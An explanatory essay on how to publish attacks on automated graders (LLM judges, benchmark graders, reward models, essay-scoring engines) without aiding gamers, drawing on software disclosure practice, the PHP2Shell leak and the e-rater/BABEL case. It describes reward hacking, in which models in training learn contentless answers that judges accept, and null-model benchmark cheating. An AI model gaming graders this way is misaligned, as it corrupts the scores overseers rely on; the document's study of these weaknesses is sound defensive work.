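# Publishing attacks on automated grading and evaluation systems without helping people game them

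## What automated graders are and what a published attack can reveal

An automated grader is a system that scores work without a human reading it. Essay-scoring engines in schools are a familiar example. AI developers now use automated graders to rank their models, to check whether a model has passed a test, and to produce the scores that new models learn from. Researchers regularly find ways to get high marks from these systems without doing the work those marks should reflect. They then have to decide what to publish, when, and whom to tell first. A detailed account is what security researchers call dual-use, because it helps the people who maintain the grader and lets other researchers check the claim, but also helps anyone who wants an undeserved score.

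### Three kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. For example, a phone company might give the judge a customer's question about resetting a router, along with replies from two chatbots, and the judge might choose the second reply. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and sorts judging by how many answers the judge receives at once. The judge scores a single answer, compares two, or ranks a longer list.

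A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, and a benchmark grader is the code or model that decides whether a system has passed one of them. If the task is to repair a bug in a calendar program, the grader runs a series of tests on the edited code and returns "pass" or "fail". Other tasks need other methods. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes graders that compare a system's text with a stored answer, search the text for that answer, or have an LLM judge decide.

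A reward model is a model whose scores steer the training of another model. Given a request for a birthday message and one draft, it might output a single number, such as 0.7. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers build reward models from comparisons. People pick the better of two replies to the same request, and the reward model learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. The model in training then writes replies and shifts toward whatever scores well. An LLM judge can fill the same role. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a setup in which a judge compares each answer with a reference solution, and the model in training receives a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

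### Win rates and false positives

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a reference model. If a judge compares their answers to 200 questions and picks the model's answer over the reference model's on 120, the win rate is 60%. Both answers to a question may still be bad, since the judge only has to choose between them.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers that a grader accepts as correct. A grader that accepts 8 of 100 such answers has a rate of 8%. At that rate, a model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right would also get credit for 40 of its wrong answers, for a reported score of 54%. The error is much larger if the grader accepts one particular kind of empty answer 80% of the time, because a program that returns only that answer would score about 80% without solving any problems.

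Automated graders vary widely in how often they accept worthless answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) submitted an example of each of 14 kinds of worthless answer to seven openly available judges on 471 math problems. One judge accepted a certain worthless answer on 63% of the problems. The model it was built from accepted the same answer on 13%, and a third judge accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4%. The judge with the 63% rate was still more accurate on normal answers than the model it was built from, at 97.9% against 93.3%, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the weakness. Benchmark graders have similar flaws. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on a test of airline customer service, beating an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the grader counted these as successes on tasks designed to be impossible.

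### Accidental bias and deliberate attack

Some of a grader's errors are consistent biases that nobody planned. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, reports that LLM judges may favor longer responses, particular writing styles, answers in a certain position, or systems that resemble the judge itself. A developer with a wordy model can win more comparisons without knowing that the judge favors length.

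In a deliberate attack, someone sets out to raise the score. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this intentional cheating from unintended bias, and shows that a "null model" that gives every question the same irrelevant reply can reach an 86.5% win rate on one popular benchmark. But the two differ more in intent than in mechanism. A developer who learns from a paper that a judge overrates long answers, and pads a model's answers for that reason, is exploiting an accidental bias on purpose. So even a routine study of judge bias gives readers information they could use to inflate scores.

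People might use an attack for quite different reasons. Zheng and colleagues note that a high win rate brings publicity to a newly released model, which gives developers a commercial motive. Students can get higher marks from a scoring engine, and authors can get a better review if a reviewer hands the manuscript to an LLM. A gamer, meaning anyone or anything that seeks a high score without doing the work, can also be an AI model in training.

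That last case requires no motive. Reward hacking is when an AI model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists its usual symptoms: repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text that a reward model scores highly and people judge poorly. Zhao and colleagues discovered their judge's weakness through reward hacking, when a training run collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) with no reasoning, and the judge kept rewarding them.

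Lyu and colleagues studied which loophole a model finds first. Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from their small starting model matched any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer, so they planted examples in the data for an earlier training stage. In all 12 of the main runs where the model went on to exploit the judge, the first kind it exploited was the one with the highest product of how often the model already produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The false positive rate alone identified that kind in only 6. A published rate is therefore an incomplete guide to what a model in training will do, which also depends a good deal on the examples it has already been trained on.

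### Five levels of detail

A researcher with a working attack can choose how much of it to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that AI researchers can release basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks or easy-to-use tools, and that each helps different people. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) describes eight levels, from the idea alone to ready-made software, with the risk of misuse rising at each. For attacks on graders, five levels are enough.

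| What the publication gives | Defender of the grader | Replicator | Gamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence**: the grader has a weakness | A reason to investigate | A claim with nothing to test | A hint that searching may pay off |
| **Class**: the general kind of input that triggers it | A place to look and a start on a general repair | Enough to design a similar test | A direction for trial and error |
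| **Measured effect**: how often it works, and on which graders | A basis for deciding what to repair first | A figure to compare with new results | A guide to the weakest graders |
| **Procedure**: how the researchers found it | A way to retest the grader after a repair | The means to repeat the search, including on other graders | A source of fresh exploits, given skill and computing power |
| **Working exploit**: text, code or data that raises a score as it stands | A ready test case | An exact check of the reported figure | A higher score with no further work |

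The paper by Zhao and colleagues covers all five levels. It reports that LLM judges have a weakness, that the weakness involves answers without content, and that false positive rates run as high as 80%. It also describes how the researchers looked for more such answers, and it prints the answers. Knowing the class of this attack is unusually close to knowing the exact text, because an answer without content is short and easy to guess. Withholding the text would therefore have done little to prevent misuse. It would do more for a long, machine-optimized exploit, which an ordinary reader could hardly reproduce from knowing its class.

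Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who gains most from publication helps in reading the table. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but unable to discover it alone. Code and finished tools extend that zone to people with little skill. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also sketched this relation between openness and required skill. A student with an essay due tomorrow would benefit greatly from a paragraph to paste in, but not from a search procedure. A company with engineers and a computing budget may well benefit more from the procedure, which can keep producing new exploits after a maintainer blocks a known one. Some evidence suggests that blocking a single pattern has limited effect. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that made the grader reject one kind of worthless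 answer, and in every run the model in training went on to exploit another kind.

Withholding material also hurts honest readers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language systems and found 36% of them functionally closed-source. Defenders must then rebuild the attack before they can test against it, and attackers may benefit from the delay. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of AI systems attacking unpublished software flaws, withheld its exploit instructions and raw records while disclosure was pending, and acknowledged that this limits others' ability to rerun the study.

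### When to publish, and to whom

Deciding how much detail to publish doesn't settle when to publish it or who should see it. Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, including the working exploit. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, explains in *Disclosure Choices* that this lets users learn the full extent of the problem and press the vendor for a repair, and lets other researchers confirm the finding. *Context Over Content* (2026), which found that LLM judges become more lenient when the prompt signals that their verdict has consequences, took this approach and released all its code and prompts, arguing that silence was riskier because automated safety evaluators are already widely used. But wide use increases both the number of people who need the warning and the number of places where an exploit would work.

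Coordinated disclosure means telling the system's owner first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the finder and the vendor negotiating the date, sometimes through a third party. It distinguishes this from "responsible" disclosure, in which the finder sets the date and the vendor has to adapt. In both cases, the published account can be full or partial.

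Gated release means giving sensitive material only to people who apply and get approval. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a form of controlled access for its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) publishes each system's overall grade, along with the automated grader's scoring rubric and measured error rates. It withholds the attack prompts and code, as well as the grader's component models, prompts and decision thresholds. Authorized auditors and researchers may see the withheld material under controlled conditions. This is partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers can train against public prompts and optimize against public graders, which raises scores without making any system safer. The only inspection reported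 so far is a review of the attack code by a member organization, so controlled access has not yet been shown to provide scrutiny from outside the consortium.

### How graders differ from ordinary software

All three options have roots in software security, where conditions favor them. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that it reaches many users automatically. They warn AI researchers not to assume the same is true of AI. Their examples are text generators and cloned voices, but the warning applies to graders too.

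Someone who finds a weakness in a benchmark often has no obvious place to report it. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes a named contact person and a feedback channel among its 46 criteria for a good benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked 56 medical benchmarks and found that 35 had no public feedback channel and 45 had no clear maintenance plan, although 55 had their materials online, where anyone could study them for weaknesses. These figures cover only medicine. They also count any public channel, even though a public comment page is a poor place to send a working exploit.

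Where an owner exists, they may control only part of the problem. The three benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues attacked all used the same OpenAI model as judge, so the people running them could change the judge's instructions but not repair the model. Weaknesses also carry over between models. Zhao and colleagues got false positives from both open and proprietary judges, and Al Masoud and colleagues cite experiments by Maloyan and Namiot in which attacks on one open-source judge worked on another 50% to 63% of the time. Warning only one owner therefore leaves the others exposed, but warning them all tells many people about the attack. One judge in Lyu and colleagues' tests was nearly immune, though, so finders can't assume that judges share a weakness without testing them.

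Repairing a grader changes how it measures, a problem that software patches mostly avoid. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing length bias in reward models also lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Some repairs do less harm. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge until it accepted almost none of their contentless answers, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Even then, scores from the old and new judges are not comparable, which is why Reuel and colleagues want benchmark developers to label minor corrections and release major ones as a new version.

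Repairing a grader does not correct the scores it has already given, which stay in papers and on leaderboards and may have guided the training of later models. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, were incorrect because the grader's tests let faulty code through. Correcting such errors requires scoring the old work again, which is often difficult. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results.

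## What software security learned about publishing exploits

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files or take over a server. Anyone who finds one must decide whether and how to publish it, much like a researcher who has fooled a grader. Security researchers have argued over that decision for decades, and AI researchers now borrow many of their answers.

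### From secrecy to deadlines

Telling only the vendor about a flaw until a fix is ready keeps it from attackers who don't already know about it, but a vendor under no outside pressure can take as long as it likes to fix it. Members of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, worked for more than a decade under rules that let the vendor choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and that vendors never fixed some flaws.

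Full disclosure puts pressure on slow vendors, but it also helps anyone who reads the details exploit the flaw before a fix arrives. Even so, CERT/CC doesn't simply keep unfixed flaws secret. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that without a responsible route to publication, finders often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act, and that many such disclosures include working exploits.

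As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) announced in October 2000 that it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. This gave vendors time to work on a fix and let finders know when the flaw would become public. CERT/CC still declined to publish exploit code, as Government Technology reported that year. Project Zero also sets deadlines but later took the opposite view on this most sensitive level of detail, and publishes code that demonstrates the flaw along with its technical description.

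### The deadlines in force

CERT/CC still waits 45 days before publishing a vulnerability. It considers that deadline already tough for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes sooner when attacks have begun, and later when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

Project Zero changed its rules for publishing vulnerability details on November 13, 2026. Until then, a vendor had 90 days to produce a fix, and if it met the deadline, users had another 30 days to install the fix before the details came out. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a single 90-day count from the day of the report, after which the details come out whether or not the vendor has released a patch. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor patches on day 47 and the details still come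 out on day 90.

Silvanovich attributes the change to language models, which help attackers find flaws and work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs. The models make this so fast that Project Zero now assumes attackers can identify the flaw as soon as a patch appears, so the extra 30 days offer little protection. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. It is shortening the deadline in stages because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some vendors might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet.

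Anthropic, an AI developer whose models also find software flaws, is moving to faster disclosure. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a 90-day window made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, and that the company now sees more cases of separate parties finding the same flaw. Its policy differs from Project Zero's in two ways. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for more severe flaws, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find a flaw. Anthropic also still waits after a patch before sharing full technical details, though it is cutting that wait from 45 days to 30.

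| Organization | Time from report to publication | If attacks have begun |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually sooner, case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days now, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days now; for reports made from January 1, 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days |

Silvanovich's point about patches applies to any grader whose code is public. A benchmark maintainer who adds a rule against some kind of empty answer shows anyone who reads the code which answers used to pass, and copies of the old version will still accept them. The operator of a closed grader can make the same fix without revealing anything, so delaying publication after a fix protects closed graders more than open ones.

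Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the affected vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details (Willis, 2025). This early warning is meant for companies that build on someone else's software and have to pass the fix on to their own users. Many benchmark operators are in that position, because they rent their judge from an AI company. Willis calls the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but events in October 2026 cast some doubt on that claim.

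### Do deadlines and public exploits work?

Project Zero's records are the best argument for deadlines. By July 2025 the team had counted 2,131 flaws reported under its 90-day rule, and had published only 95 of them without a patch. In February 2015 it began to offer a 14-day extension to vendors who promised a fix within that time. Of the 1,927 flaws counted from then on, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, which left 60 with no patch. So about four-fifths of the flaws that missed the 90-day deadline had a fix two weeks later. Vendors had to commit to a date to get the extension, so some clustering of fixes before the extended deadline is expected, but the pattern does suggest that they were working to the deadline.

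These figures can't show how quickly the same vendors would have moved without a deadline. Project Zero offers two examples as evidence of the deadline's effect. One vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team picked both examples and has an interest in showing that its policy works. It also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying other people's reports, some of which could have been more serious.

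The evidence on exploit code is weaker. Project Zero argues that its demonstrations rarely help attackers, because a real attack usually chains several flaws and the published code covers only one. Someone skilled enough to supply the rest could usually attack without the published code. The team says opportunists reuse flaws about as often whether they were published before or after a patch, but it gives no counts. The code also lets defenders check that a patch works, recognize attacks and decide what to fix first.

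Project Zero concedes, however, that attackers may quickly reuse a "full chain" exploit, one that carries out the whole attack. Most working exploits against graders are full chains. For example, text that makes an LLM judge accept a wrong answer works on its own, so anyone who copies it gets the higher score. Publishing exploits against graders still helps defenders, partly by letting them check a claim exactly, but the main reason for thinking the code harmless doesn't apply. On this point, CERT/CC's 2000 policy of publishing the flaw but withholding the exploit looks like the better model.

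### When publication helps the defender

AI researchers have borrowed from security before. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss this episode before setting out the conditions under which publication helps.

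In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a model to explain why programmers publish their code while armies hide their minefields. He argued that openness helps open-source software because its flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and outsiders who learn of a flaw can help fix it. An army, by contrast, can learn little from outsiders about where to put its mines.

An open judge is much like open-source software, because anyone can download it, test it as often as they like and train a repaired version. A closed grader that allows each competitor a few submissions is closer to the minefield. Outsiders have little chance to map its weaknesses and can't repair them, so a published exploit gives gamers something they would have struggled to find. But the minefield comparison doesn't cover the case where the grader's owner ignores private reports and publication may be the only way to get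 it repaired.

The first question in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other. For graders, this depends on the attack, since short empty answers are much easier to guess than long machine-optimized ones. It also depends on whether attackers have reason to keep the attack secret. A company that has found a way up a leaderboard has good reason to hide it from rivals, but a student whose essay is graded on a fixed scale loses nothing by telling friends.

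Researchers often also justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reason because every researcher in a field could use it at once. They suggest asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" For a paper that attacks a grader, this means considering the effects of a steady supply of published exploits rather than just one.

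A second condition is whether attackers can use what they read. That depends partly on whether the publication contains everything they need, as a working exploit against a grader usually does, and partly on whether knowledge meant for defense also helps the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When its developers filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. A published filter for suspicious answers carries the same risk, because someone gaming the grader can revise an answer until it passes.

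Publishing an exploit helps defenders only if the system's owner learns something new from it, someone has the time and skill to work on a fix, and a fix exists. A benchmark grader that counts empty responses as successes needs a change to its code. An LLM judge may have learned its weakness in training, and a new line in its instructions may not remove it. Detection is a partial substitute for a fix, since an operator who spots an exploit later can withdraw the score. That may deter a student or a company, but not an AI model in training, which adjusts to the scores it receives at the time.

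Finally, the fix has to reach everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast a website, where one change takes effect at once, with mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. A team that runs its own leaderboard can fix it like a website, but a judge that hundreds of laboratories have downloaded is closer to the locks, because each laboratory has to hear of the repair, install it and accept that its new scores no longer match its old ones.

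Overall, graders meet these conditions less reliably than ordinary software does, and open judges and single-owner benchmarks fail different ones. But Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately limit their framework to misuse and leave out the general benefits of open science, so a result that looks harmful by their test may still be worth publishing.

### A worked example

The conditions come down to two quantities. Suppose that *g* gamers use a flaw in an average month and that it stays open for *T* months. The total amount of gaming is then *g* × *T*. Publication usually raises *g*, because more people know about the flaw, and lowers *T*, because the owner has a reason to act. With a subscript 0 for silence and 1 for publication, publication reduces gaming only if

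*g*₁ × *T*₁ < *g*₀ × *T*₀.

So publication has to shorten the flaw's life by a larger factor than it increases the number of people who exploit it. All the numbers below are invented.

| Invented case | Silence | Full publication |
|---|---|---|
| A leaderboard with an active maintainer | 4 gamers × 18 months = 72 | 20 gamers × 2 months = 40 |
| A judge that many laboratories have downloaded | 4 gamers × 18 months = 72 | 20 gamers × 12 months = 240 |

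In both cases, publication brings five times as many gamers. The leaderboard's maintainer repairs the flaw in a ninth of the time it would take without publication, so total gaming falls. The laboratories using the judge take a year to replace their copies, so total gaming there more than triples. With 20 gamers a month, publication leaves total gaming unchanged if the fix takes 3.6 months.

Warning the owner first cuts the leaderboard's total by 80% compared with full publication, but cuts the judge's by only about 13%. If the leaderboard's maintainer needs two months and the researchers publish only after the repair, the total drops to 4 × 2 = 8. If the researchers give the judge's owner the same two months but the copies still take a year to replace, the total is 4 × 2 + 20 × 10 = 208. A delay helps little when old copies stay in use. Withholding the exploit could do more. If it kept the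 number of gamers to 6 a month, the total over 12 months would be 72, the same as with silence, though it could also slow the repair.

The sum treats every use as equally harmful, but one company that trains a model on corrupted scores may do more damage than a hundred students. It also leaves out the people who read the scores. Once they know a grader is unreliable, they can discount its results, so gaming can become more common after publication and still mislead fewer people.

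### The argument over embargoes in 2026

Keeping a flaw secret seems most justified when few people would find it on their own, and AI has weakened that assumption. An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date, usually so that everyone who must distribute the fix can prepare. On April 28, 2026, the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley asked on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with a language model. Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any such flaw, and to stop handling these reports in secret.

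Several people on the list agreed. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued that maintainers should treat flaws found with public models as already known, because they can't tell who else has used the same tool and kept quiet about the result. Secrecy can also delay the patch. Bachmeyer quoted Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat and had seen several independent groups report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Tarreau (2026), another developer in the thread, already worked this way, merging and releasing fixes promptly and leaving unneeded details out of the public notes. Maintainers could therefore treat a flaw as known by repairing it openly, without publishing an exploit.

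The objections concerned how easy rediscovery is and who would do the extra work. Dahlman (2026) replied to Stanley that a flaw found by a small model on a home computer differs from one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. AI had also made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, so dropping embargoes would add interruptions without adding people to do the repairs. Tarreau answered that a determined attacker could run a small model many times. Gutmann (2026) noted that one model gave at least partly different findings each time it received the same request. This complicates both positions, because two people with the same tool may find different flaws, but anyone who keeps asking will find more.

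The company ROI AI objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent about a dozen reports to one project without hearing of any. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer such reports, so the lack of replies was weak evidence that duplicates were rare. Lang's observation is better evidence, but it came without a count and concerned people who report flaws, so it is only indirect evidence of what attackers find. Red Hat's own public position is more cautious. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

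Rediscovery can reverse the second result in the invented example. If AI tools let 15 gamers a month find the judge's weakness without any publication, silence leads to 15 × 18 = 270 uses, against 240 with full publication. Weaknesses may well be easier to find in graders than in software, because someone testing a judge sees the score at once and doesn't have to work out whether suspicious code is really exploitable. But this applies only where gamers can test freely, and an exploit that takes a lot of computing power to find is still worth withholding.

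### The PHP leak of October 2026

A large embargo broke down that autumn. Many websites run on the programming language PHP, and two flaws in it let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a security audit found one of them in 2024. PHP's developers knew of no way to turn it into a full attack, disagreed about how to fix it, and repeatedly stopped and restarted work on the fix. An outside review by AI companies in August 2026 showed how serious the flaw was. By then it had been known privately for about two years, which supports the old complaint about secrecy without a deadline.

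The repair was slow for good reasons. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the formal report to August 27 and the first proposed fix to September 25, and notes that the final fix changed 390 files. A strict 30-day deadline would have expired one day after that proposal, with the patch still weeks away. CERT/CC and Anthropic allow more time for difficult repairs, and this case suggests they are right to.

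The PHP developers planned to publish on Thursday, October 22. Two days earlier, an anonymous post, a screenshot of an exploit tool and a short video of it in use appeared online, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The developers moved the release up to October 21. Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, shipped fixed versions more than six hours before the new release time.

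*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other companies had confirmed attacks using the flaws, and that disclosure guidelines therefore justified an early release. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that they had seen only people probing for a way in. He said that close to 100 vendors were keeping to the embargo and that some were still preparing their fixes. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

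Other reports partly support both sides. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. Someone was therefore trying to exploit PHP three days before the public leak, having either learned of the flaw through an earlier leak or found it independently. But these attempts may not have succeeded, and the PHP security team knew of no working exploit in use when it released the fix. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the patches came out, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that some attacks succeeded but not on a large scale. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry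 had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

The leak also gave defenders poor information. Daubois found that the rumors were right about the severity of the flaws but wrong about most of the details needed to respond. The most widely repeated stopgap applied to only one of the two flaws. For the other, none of the articles Daubois read mentioned the stopgap that the official advisory listed first. An owner who announces that a grader is broken without advising people what to do in the meantime leaves room for similar guesswork.

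For graders, the most important detail may be how Chainguard found the flaw. By Lorenc's account, one of the original researchers told the company on October 16 only that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and an AI model asked simply to look for serious vulnerabilities. Lorenc was defending the early release and had reason to make the search sound easy, but the episode still weakens Willis's assurance that announcing a flaw's existence gives attackers nothing useful. A hint that a particular judge has a weakness could prompt a similar search, and people trying to game that judge could test every guess against it if they had free access.

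## Essay-scoring engines: attacks the vendor invited and attacks it did not

Researchers were fooling software that scores student essays two decades before LLM judges became common. One such engine, e-rater, belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school and the TOEFL test of English. ETS invited one attack on e-rater and later faced an uninvited one, so the case allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of attack.

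E-rater doesn't read for meaning. It measures features of an essay, such as grammar errors, the length and rarity of the words, and the number and length of its parts, and combines them in a weighted sum:

score = *c* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *c* is a constant, each *f* is a measured feature and each *w* is a weight. ETS chooses the weights that bring the totals closest to the scores people gave a large set of earlier essays. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares such features to a house full of books. The owner is probably well read, but people who don't read can buy books too. If rare words raise the total, they raise it even when the sentence around them makes no sense.

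### The invited attack

Before using e-rater on the GRE, ETS asked people to try to trick it. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) reports the outcome, and *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a shorter account. ETS told participants how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. It asked them to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one it would score too low for each of two essay questions. Two trained readers then scored the essays without knowing what each writer had intended.

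Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and some of ETS's own assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays. They expected 30 to score too high, and 26 did, but only 10 of the 24 they expected to score too low did so. Eight of the 26 inflated scores were at least two points too high on a six-point scale. Repeated text produced the largest errors, but rambling or illogical essays also got undeserved marks if they had enough of the features e-rater counted.

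E-rater came within one point of the human readers on about 65% of these essays. In a separate ETS study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, who had no reason to trick it, the figure was 93%. As with the math judge that Lyu and colleagues tested, e-rater's accuracy on ordinary work hid its weakness to deliberate tricks.

ETS published the general strategies that had worked. For the GRE, at least, this posed little risk, because e-rater didn't begin scoring that exam until 2008. In a later summary, also called *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) credit the study with leading to flags that send repetitive essays to human raters. ETS also added filters for off-topic essays. The summary doesn't date the first of these repairs, so it is unknown how quickly ETS made them.

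Publication also gave ETS's critics evidence to cite. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013) listed the study in a statement opposing machine scoring and noted its conclusion that e-rater should not be used without human scorers. A vendor that expects critics to cite its findings against it has a reason to keep its next challenge private, and outsiders would then not know the challenge had taken place.

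An invited challenge leaves the vendor to decide what gets fixed, as does a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws. ETS's repairs dealt with repetition and off-topic essays, which software can detect fairly easily. The study had also shown that poorly reasoned essays could score well, and that problem remained 13 years later.

### BABEL

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, had fooled scoring engines before, and their defenders had answered that expert writers could do this but students could not. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman describes testing that claim with a program less intelligent than any student, which he and three undergraduates built in 2014. It took up to three keywords and produced a long, fluent-looking but meaningless essay.

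The work took four weekly meetings. The team based the design largely on features that ETS researchers had described in print, so both attacks began with information from the vendor. All four engines the team could reach gave the essays high scores. Pearson, another testing company, had already refused Perelman access to its engine in 2012 because, one of its vice presidents said, he wanted "to show why it doesn't work." The team reached e-rater by paying for an online GRE practice service, which scored 38 of the essays. Sixteen got the top score of 6, 18 got a 5, and four got a 4.

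The team released nearly everything. According to Curmudgucation's *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a post on an education blog, anyone could use the generator online for free for a while. Perelman also posted sample essays with e-rater's feedback and a table of scores, and demonstrated the program on Japanese television. Of the five levels of detail, only the procedure was incomplete, because the team never fully described how the generator worked. This made little difference, since the program produced a new exploit on request.

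Later in 2014, Perelman asked ETS for access to run a different study, comparing its classroom writing tool with the grammar checker in Microsoft Word. *Why ETS Might Not Want to Let Les Perelman In* (Carbone, 2014) summarizes ETS's terms. ETS wanted to review the findings and have any errors corrected. If Perelman rejected its corrections, he could still publish, but without naming ETS or its products. ETS didn't dispute this account of its terms but denied that they amounted to censorship.

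Perelman had offered to show ETS the results and discuss them before release, which is close to coordinated disclosure. He refused only to let ETS remove its name. That refusal was reasonable, because schools and universities can't reconsider using a faulty grader if nobody tells them which one it is.

Carbone had some sympathy for the vendors, who had little reason to help a critic test their products with text that students wouldn't write. He suggested that researchers buy the software and try it in a real class, as a consumer magazine buys the products it reviews. Perelman replied that ETS's terms for classroom use barred published research without its permission.

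### ETS builds a detector

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe ETS's technical response in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They used the public generator to make more than 100,000 essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version scored some of them lower, but still much higher than they deserved. The generator's public release let ETS confirm the problem on far more essays than Perelman's 38.

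They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts essays into groups, using e-rater's measurements. It correctly sorted all 41,260 test essays, which were not used in training. Of these, 21,851 came from BABEL and 19,409 from real test-takers.

This was a fairly easy test because BABEL's vocabulary is so unusual that its essays barely overlapped with real ones on some of e-rater's measurements. The result shows that the classifier recognizes BABEL, and Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch. They also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely the words in an essay relate in meaning. This largely separated BABEL's essays from real ones on four writing tasks, but the two overlapped considerably on a fifth, which asks test-takers to compare two sources.

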